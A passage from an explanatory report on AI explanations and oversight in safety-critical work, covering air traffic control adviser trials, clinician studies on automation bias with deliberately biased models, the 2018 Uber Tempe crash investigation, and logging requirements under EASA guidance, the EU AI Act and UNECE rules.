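Style clearly mattered, but not in a consistent direction. The optimal advice in Italy came early and involved small turns. In Sweden it came late and aimed for twice the legal minimum separation, which many controllers reduced. The personal advice was also less personal than its name suggests. Westin and colleagues didn't have enough data to train a network for each controller, so they built the models from patterns in six solutions per scenario. Most controllers hadn't solved the same conflict the same way each time.

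The effect on workload may be due to chance. The researchers could test three effects (style, display and the two together) on four measures (agreement, workload, response time and the change in distance) in each of four site-and-scenario combinations. That makes 48 tests, of which two or three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Nine passed, and the workload result was only just below the threshold (p = 0.044).

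More detailed displays had no significant overall effect on any measure, and if anything made controllers respond less favourably. Each site had only 14 to 18 controllers, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But Westin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the added detail made it easier for controllers to see that they disagreed with the advice, because it was mostly about distance. They split the controllers at each site by how close their usual distance was to the optimal advice. In Italian scenario B with the full display, the half whose usual distance was closer to the advice typically left the distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.6 miles. The researchers made this split after noticing the pattern, and each half had only seven or nine people, so the finding needs a new test.

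*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, also from MAHALO, uses the term "Peculiar AI" for a system whose advice is strange but clearly explained. A controller might understand such a system perfectly, still refuse its advice, and be right to do so. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of an explanation. A better measure is whether people accept good advice and refuse bad advice, which MAHALO didn't set out to test.

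### Experts preferred the plain answer

Another EU project, ARTIMATION, compared a plain display of a solution with two richer ones. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 21 people. About half were experienced controllers, mostly instructors, and the rest were students near the end of their training. A genetic algorithm solved each conflict by generating many sets of trajectories, keeping mostly the best and recombining them.

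The plain display showed the new trajectories and the orders to give. A heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe routes and red areas where it had found conflicts. A storyboard showed the solution as a series of pictures, with an alternative and the latest moment to act. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for 30 to 60 seconds, drew their own solution and rated the display. These are average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

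| Statement | Conflict | Plain | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| | Hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| | Hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The richer displays were meant to show why the algorithm chose a solution, but they made no difference on that question. All these averages are multiples of one ninth, so they probably come from nine of the 21 participants. Trust didn't differ significantly between displays either, though students trusted the advice more than experts did.

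In the debriefing, all the experts preferred the plain display because it was clear and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students would also choose it for future use. Some participants warned that the heat map could cover important information on the radar. Experts were reluctant to accept any solution that wasn't theirs, partly because they might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong.

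The plain display had an advantage because it resembled tools the experts already used. But participants had up to a minute for a single conflict and nothing else to do, which should have favoured the detailed displays. Many thought the detailed displays would be more useful in training, where a student could see the reasons first and then work with a simpler display. Two warned against introducing them too early, because students might copy the machine before developing their own strategy.

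### What controllers and pilots asked for

In a third project, TAPAS, Valle, Lema and colleagues had Spanish controllers use a conflict adviser in three days of simulation. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* reports that the controllers wanted to see the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, the closest distance, the best solution, and when to send the aircraft back to its planned route. They preferred a single solution by default, with the option to look for others. These preferences are close to the short version of the Alpha 12 advisory.

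The project also tested a tool that balances traffic against capacity a day ahead. Its users wanted to trace a measure down to the flights it affected, but found step-by-step details of the algorithm excessive outside training and certification. They already trust a program that assigns delays, even though they can't see how it works, because it solves the problem. In both trials, people were more interested in the effects of a solution than in the reasons for it.

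Project Bluebird in Britain designed its displays around what controllers look for. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from controllers who thought aloud while watching two agents control simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and chooses one clearance at a time, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Both displays marked the "relevant aircraft", the traffic that limited what the agent could do with a given aircraft. Falcon's display also showed its plans.

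The explanations let controllers find faults in the agents. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind might catch up with it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, a difference one controller dismissed as "basically nothing". Falcon's complete plans were useful but took more effort to read. Controllers still could not understand some mistakes, such as Hawk's failure to let an aircraft return to its own navigation. They rightly trusted an agent less as they watched it repeat a mistake.

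Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, found that British controllers learn where a tool works well from their own and each other's experience, and keep adjusting that judgement, rather than simply trusting or distrusting the tool. An explanation could help by showing how the tool has classified the current situation.

Pilots choosing a new destination have more time than controllers and may want more options. In the EU project HAIKU, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, showed six airline pilots an assistant for rerouting a flight from Marseille to Munich around bad weather. The pilots could tell it to prioritize passenger comfort, airline profit or their own "cognitive comfort". The Level 1B version offered three routes, the 2A version only one for minor threats, and the 2B version two.

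The pilots generally found the 1B version most useful and the 2A version least useful, although they decided fastest with 2A. Hentati and colleagues suspect that the pilots sometimes took 2A's route because it was there. The comparison can't separate the effect of the AI level from that of the number of routes, and with six pilots it shows only tendencies. Overall trust in AI didn't change. Pilots had trouble understanding "cognitive comfort", and the researchers want to address this through training.

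HAIKU's designers also let users choose how much detail they see. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* describes layered explanations, which a tower controller can open one layer at a time to see why an assistant has changed the order of aircraft. This meets EXP-16 without filling the screen, but a controller in a hurry may never open the layer that contains a warning. Anything the controller must know before acting should therefore be in the top layer.

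### When the system leaves its ODD

Under EXP-18 and EXP-19, training and instructions should include procedures for responding to warnings from the ODD and confidence monitors, and the user should learn about unsafe conditions early enough to correct them.

Imagine a conflict adviser whose ODD assumes that aircraft follow their flight plans or clearances. A line of storms forms, and several crews begin to deviate. The message might be: "Conflict advice off: aircraft avoiding weather. Alpha 12 still on advised heading." It gives the cause, says what has stopped working and identifies the aircraft that needs checking first. The controller could then follow a procedure like this one:

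1. Discard any advice not yet sent to an aircraft.
2. Check every aircraft that is still flying a clearance based on the system's advice, starting with the one closest to other traffic.
3. Resolve conflicts without the adviser, and ask the supervisor to limit incoming traffic if necessary.
4. Switch the advice back on only when conditions have stayed within the ODD for a set time.

When confidence in a single advisory is low, the system can withhold that advisory and prompt the controller to solve the conflict, while keeping the rest of its advice available.

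Step 2 is harder at Level 2A, where the system may have issued clearances itself. The controller may not remember clearances they didn't give, so the display should list those still in force. Both Bluebird displays already have a running list of current and recent clearances. Step 3 depends on how busy the sector is. If managers have let in more traffic because the adviser makes it manageable, no message will give the controller enough time to take over. The traffic limit should therefore be one the controller can handle alone, at least until the supervisor has reduced the flow.

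TAPAS offers some evidence that controllers can take over when automation fails. In runs where its highly automated conflict system malfunctioned, the controllers noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts. But they were fully trained and in practice, and they worried that they would lose this skill after years of only watching such a system. A better warning wouldn't restore the skill, so procedures would also have to include regular practice without the system.

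### Clear to the user, false to the model

A controller can judge whether an explanation is clear, relevant and on time, but usually can't tell whether it describes what the network did. EXP-17 makes the company responsible for this, and EASA doesn't suggest a method.

In the TAPAS flow tool, a neural network assigned delays to flights, and a decision tree trained to imitate the network explained its decisions. If such a tree gave the same answer as the network in 95% of cases, 50 out of 1,000 explanations would justify a decision the network didn't make. The system can detect these cases by comparing the two answers, and withhold the explanation when they differ.

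The other 950 are more difficult, because two models can agree for different reasons. Suppose a conflict network has learned to turn the slower aircraft, which in its training data is nearly always the one passing behind. A tree that imitates it might give the explanation "Turn Alpha 12, because it will pass behind." Controllers would find this convincing, since they often use the same rule. But when the faster aircraft passes behind, the network will turn the wrong one. Engineers could find the fault in a simulator by swapping the two speeds, keeping the order in which the aircraft reach the crossing point the same, and checking whether the advice changes.

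MAHALO's text explanations gave the distance that the advice was meant to achieve. The program behind the optimal advice adjusted a separation distance. The network behind the group advice had learned from controllers' solutions to choose among sixteen options, each a range of headings for one of the aircraft. For that network, the distance may have been only a result of the chosen heading, not a reason for choosing it, so an explanation could give the correct distance and still misrepresent how the system worked.

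Even a display drawn directly from an algorithm's records can mislead. ARTIMATION's heat map blurred each trajectory, so green could spread slightly beyond the routes the algorithm had tested. A controller who placed an aircraft near the edge of a green area could therefore be choosing an untested route.

For urgent advice, the safest explanation is probably one that a conventional program can calculate without the network. The 7.7 miles for Alpha 12 follows from the positions, speeds and turn, whatever made the network suggest that turn, and the controller can check the figure against the radar. The TAPAS controllers also asked for this kind of information. Statements about the network's reasons should appear only after engineers have tested them by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the advice changes too.

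## Clinicians: do explanations help people catch a wrong model?

Safety arguments for AI often rely on a trained user as the last check, who will notice bad advice and overrule it. Medical researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice, with and without explanations. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

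### How a better average can hide missed errors

Overreliance means following advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means refusing advice when it is right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) and other work use the term "appropriate reliance" for using correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. An explanation can reduce one error while increasing the other. In an invented example, a model advises on 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. The example assumes that refusing wrong advice always leads to the right decision.

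| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 765 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong advice refused | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct decisions in total | 805 | 840 |
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 60 | 70 |

Explanations raise the clinicians' accuracy from 80.5% to 84%, although clinicians now follow 70 wrong recommendations instead of 60. The gain also depends on the model staying accurate. If the hospital bought a new scanner that left the model right only half the time, and the clinicians' habits didn't change, explanations would lower their accuracy from 62.5% to 60% just when the hospital most needed somebody to notice a problem.

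Even on average, explanations add only a small gain. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 27 articles. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without explanations. That smaller gain would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. It was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could be due to chance, and 0.28 in the weakest studies. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others.

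Results in medicine are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies that measured performance. Five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. In one experiment that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates among the more reliable, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant.

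These averages don't separate responses to right and wrong advice, but two experiments do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain must have come from following right advice more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found in an exploratory analysis that explanations written by a language model made people follow predictions more often, largely when the predictions were wrong. Participants' accuracy hardly changed.

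### The JAMA study

The best-known test with clinicians is a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the participant judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or some combination of them.

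The first two vignettes had no AI input and served as the baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions with explanations (226) or only the predictions (231). Each explanation was a heat map on the X-ray, meant to show which areas influenced the model's prediction.

Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs such as low bone density, which are related to age but not to pneumonia.

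The Hospitalist reported these changes from the baseline accuracy of 73%, in percentage points:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. The heat maps recovered at most about a fifth of the loss, and Healthcare Dive notes that this improvement of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding) was not significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

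Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the fault, because the maps for biased models marked only areas unrelated to the illness. Clinicians probably missed it partly because a heat map shows which area influenced the model but not how. A clinician trying to diagnose a patient would find it hard to infer from a highlighted bone that the model is responding to bone density, that density indicates age, and that the model is using age as a proxy for pneumonia.

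In this study, a common kind of image explanation did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model. The result doesn't rule out a benefit of a few points or show that other explanations would fail too. The participants were younger than average and answered a web survey. Everyone saw the baseline vignettes first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the changes from baseline. The comparison between clinicians with and without explanations doesn't have this problem, because clinicians were randomly assigned to see them or not.

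Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a wrong model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

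### When transparency hides the mistake

A heat map gives only a partial view of a model, and a complete view might work better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a formula that multiplied either two or eight features, such as floor area, by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its answer.

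People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's answers. They were no better at following it when it was right, and seeing a formula made one serious mistake harder to correct. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

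The researchers suspected that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd apartment. In a further experiment, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This is encouraging for runtime monitors, because a short warning that a case was unusual helped people catch errors more than a full account of the model did.

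Another experiment suggests that thinking before seeing advice helps. About 1,000 participants priced all twelve test apartments before they learned that a model existed, and then revised their estimates. Those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not randomly assign who would think first. They also changed other details, such as mixing the unusual apartments in with the rest instead of showing them last, so the improvement may have another cause.

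If the effect is real, hospitals could ask clinicians to enter a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. Reading the case first is probably not enough. In a later vignette study by the Michigan group, clinicians reviewed each case before seeing the predictions but did not have to commit to an answer, and wrong predictions still misled them.

### Hiding doubtful advice

That later study tested a different safeguard. If people can't recognise wrong advice, the system could withhold it, as a conflict adviser might withhold an advisory with low confidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians to treat patients with respiratory failure. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the system replaced wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". These are the results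 for the conditions where the model was wrong, apart from a few correct predictions that the researchers included to imitate an imperfect filter:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when the patient didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

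Hiding the predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments but not the missed ones, which may be the more dangerous error in these patients. Clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the conditions for which they saw a prediction may have come to mind more easily.

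The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real monitor would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would fail to hide some of them. Clinicians who had used AI tools before did recover full accuracy when the system hid predictions, but there were only 78 of them, and they were also older and more often physicians. The result raises a concern for aviation too, because a controller might take a withheld advisory to mean there is no conflict.

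### Evidence that a clinician can check

Defenders of explanation can reply that heat maps are a poor test because the clinician has to use them to judge the model, when a better explanation would help the clinician judge the patient. The enlarged cut-out that Cima and colleagues suggest for the aircraft detector works this way, because a pilot can check it without knowing anything about the network. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* gives this idea some support, reporting that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

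*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 56 medical students and doctors. They looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was wrong in six cases. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no heat map, confidence score or further diagnosis.

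When the advice was wrong, participants who had the card available looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. A safety argument depends on this behaviour, but checking the X-ray doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the experiment mainly measured where people looked. Participants with the card also seemed less likely to accept wrong advice without checking, but Han and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory.

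Other studies report better diagnoses when explanations suit the task. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists checked retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Explanations added little to accuracy overall, but for mild disease, accuracy improved significantly only when the advice came with explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* describes a study in which 50 dermatologists diagnosed the same images first with plain AI advice and then with explanations, so some of any improvement could come from seeing the images twice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions a clinician study in which explanations improved a combined score for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Such a score can improve while error detection gets worse, as the invented example shows.

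*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of warnings, provides the strongest evidence for a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light is more like a runtime monitor than an explanation, because it doesn't show how ChatGPT reached its answer. Like an ensemble, it could fail if all the models make the same mistake. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

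NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed recommendations still scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course reduced this effect.

Practice with feedback may help more. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Among studies with explanations, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations when participants never learned the right answers (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they did learn them, the combination tended to do better, by 0.3, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). This makes sense, because people can learn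 what a misleading explanation looks like only if they find out which answers were wrong. But only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition, and none assigned it at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

### From vignettes to patients

In real work, a clinician may know the patient, ask a colleague or order another test, and is accountable for the result. All of this could help them catch errors they would miss in a survey. But a ward is busier, and wrong advice may be much rarer than in the studies, where the advice was wrong in a quarter of the X-ray cases and half of the ChatGPT vignettes. After a month of good advice, a clinician may have stopped checking. Vignettes therefore can't show whether clinicians overrely on AI more or less in practice.

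Vignette studies also use ready-made images, so they miss the operator's effect on the AI's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

Evidence from routine care is scarcer and doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations got past the last check and into the final notes. But a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious harm that investigators attributed to the system. A wrong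 recommendation in the notes doesn't always injure the patient, and the model may also have prevented some errors.

Hospitals could measure how often their own clinicians catch a model's errors if they kept the right data. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Once the true diagnosis is known, the hospital can count how often clinicians changed a wrong decision to a right one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they did the reverse. If the hospital recorded only the final decision, it couldn't tell whether a clinician had made a mistake alone or copied it from the model.

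## The 2018 Tempe crash and what a system should record

After an accident, investigators also have to distinguish the machine's mistakes from a person's, using only the data that someone chose to record. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own automated driving system in the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, and employed a safety driver to take over in emergencies. The vehicle recorded its sensor data, many intermediate results and video of the driver, which allowed the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to reconstruct the crash almost second by second.

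### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's system worked in stages. It detected an object with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), assigned the object to a class, predicted its path, and changed the SUV's own plan if the two paths crossed. This is a shortened version of the NTSB's timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
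| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's path |
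| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored its earlier positions. Suppose an object is 20 feet from the SUV's lane and has moved 5 feet towards it in the last second. A program needs the earlier position as well as the latest one to work out that the object is moving and will reach the lane in four seconds.

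Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough. Even when Herzberg's classification stayed the same from one reading to the next, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it treated vehicles and bicycles as following their lanes. It might have predicted a crossing if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Uber hadn't designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

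At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding a collision would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The system held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the driver to take over, but it didn't alert her. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

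Judging from the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking then, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly braking could build up. Without the second limit, the impact speed would have been under 20 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have changed little, and the wrong predictions in the preceding seconds mattered more.

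### Which record supported which finding

| Finding | Type of record | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact | Inputs | Radar and lidar readings, the SUV's position and speed |
| Changes of class erased her earlier positions | Internal states | The class and predicted path at each moment |
| The system held back the brakes for one second | Internal states | The SUV's planned path, and the start and end of the delay |
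| The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | Outputs | Alerts and driving commands |
| The driver looked down for about five of the last six seconds | Video of the driver | The direction of her gaze |
| Her account was streaming a television show | Records from outside the vehicle | Streaming companies' data |

Investigators also needed Uber's explanation of the design to reach their findings about the system's internal states. The log showed that the system changed the object's class, but not that doing so erased the object's history.

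The SUV slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph in under four seconds because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, as the stored plan showed. Without the internal states, investigators could easily have mistaken the slowing for a weak reaction to a pedestrian.

These internal states were easy to read because Uber's system passed named results, such as "bicycle", from one stage to the next. For a single network that turned images directly into steering commands, a recorder could store only activations, which somebody would have to interpret. Even the NTSB's timeline gives only the chosen class at each moment, not the scores of the other classes or the features that made the system mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

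Recorded images can also mislead. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than in the dashboard video, where Herzberg appears only about 2 seconds before impact and the crash looks unavoidable. In a police test, an officer could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away, a distance that takes almost ten seconds to cover at 45 mph. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for the colleague, so the test doesn't show when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg.

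The driver told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the system's tablet, which showed the route and let her flag unusual events. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. The video showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was out of the camera's view, so investigators needed the streaming records for evidence of what she was looking at. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

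### EXP-08 and EXP-09: three uses for the data

EASA covers recording in two objectives. Under EXP-08, the recorded data must include the results of the input, output and confidence monitors. Under EXP-09, the company has to provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the end user. EASA distinguishes three uses:

| | Safety monitoring | Continuing assessment | Accident investigation |
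|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the data | The airline or other organisation that operates the system | The company that obtained approval for it | Official safety investigators |
| Purpose | To check that operations are safe and safeguards work | To find unexpected behaviour, problems with users, and drift | To reconstruct what happened, and in what order |
| Contents | The type, time and severity of each deviation, the inputs and outputs around it, and long-term trends | The same | The full sequence of inputs and outputs, any breakdown in cooperation with the user, and unexpected behaviour |
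| Access | Prompt and complete, with tools for reading the data and processing it automatically | The same | A memory that keeps data without power, with tools for reading it |
| Crash protection | Not needed | Not needed | Needed on aircraft, along with a way to find the memory afterwards |

Recording has to start no later than the system does and continue until the system stops. One recorder can serve all three uses. EASA often prefers a recorder separate from the AI system, which makes sense because a fault in the AI's computer could otherwise destroy the evidence of that fault. Investigators may also need voice recordings or images of the user's workstation to reconstruct how the user and the system worked together.

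Uber had data for all three purposes but made poor use of it before the crash. Managers could check the videos of drivers, but rarely did unless somebody had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the videos of the driver in the Tempe crash. Uber couldn't show how often it checked videos, because it kept records only of the checks that found a violation.

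Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and drivers said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. If engineers had searched the logs for objects whose classification kept changing, they might have found the fault before the fatal crash.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires logging in high-risk systems, but it is much less specific than EASA's guidance. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises developers to base what they log on the risk assessment and the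 system's purpose.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months is probably long enough for accident investigations, because investigators usually secure the data soon after an accident. But it is too short to compare one winter with the next, which a company may need to do to detect drift.

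The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the postponed dates for the high-risk duties. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission may limit some duties, including logging, where a product's own law gives equivalent protection.

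Articles 12 and 19 do not apply directly to aviation because it has its own rules, but the Commission must take Article 12 into account when it writes those rules. Since 27 July 2026, the Omnibus has extended this duty to seven more articles of aviation's Basic Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, aviation keeps its existing authorities and approval procedures.

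The six-month minimum is in a different section of the Act, which the Commission doesn't have to take into account for aviation. For machinery, by contrast, the Omnibus explicitly requires new rules that reflect Article 19. Aviation rules could still set their own minimum period, but for now EXP-09 gives developers a clearer idea of what to record.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The Tempe crash supports this argument. A log of the driving system alone would have shown that the driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but not where she was looking or that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

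### Rules for automated vehicles

None of the NTSB's six recommendations after Tempe was about recording, perhaps because Uber's test vehicle already recorded so much. International rules now cover recording. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires each vehicle to have a data storage system for automated driving, and manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform.

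A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. Its draft requires protection against unauthorised access and manipulation, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a draft of the recording rules. Under the draft, the system stores time-stamped events, such as switching automated driving on or off, leaving the ODD, or falling back to a safe response. Around a trigger such as a collision, it also stores continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors. Negotiators changed some recording specifications before adoption, so the final details may differ.

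Recording only when triggered saves storage, but the trigger has to detect the crash. Hitting a pedestrian barely slows a heavy SUV. In Tempe, the Volvo slowed only from 39 to 37 mph in the first 0.7 seconds after impact, and its airbags didn't deploy. Its restraint system treated a loss of 7 mph in one second as a sudden deceleration, so a recorder with the same trigger could have missed the impact itself. Engineers could instead start recording when the driving system detects an emergency, but that wouldn't cover collisions with objects the system failed to detect.

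Recording length also matters. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules stored between 8 and 15 seconds, enough to cover the first detection of Herzberg but not the driver's repeated glances at the console throughout the trip. The working group on the rules is also discussing whether to record near misses. Those recordings could be especially valuable because near misses can reveal the same faults as a crash without anyone being hurt.

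CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that rules requiring companies to keep non-essential data could raise the cost of cloud storage. This is a reasonable objection to storing all sensor data, but not to storing events, because a 100-byte entry every second would take up only 0.36 megabytes an hour.

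### Storing internal states or recomputing them

For an investigation, EASA asks for the sequence of inputs and outputs but doesn't explicitly require a network's activations. This could be enough, because engineers can run the stored inputs through the same version of a fixed network and recompute every activation. They can also apply explanation methods that didn't exist at the time of the accident.

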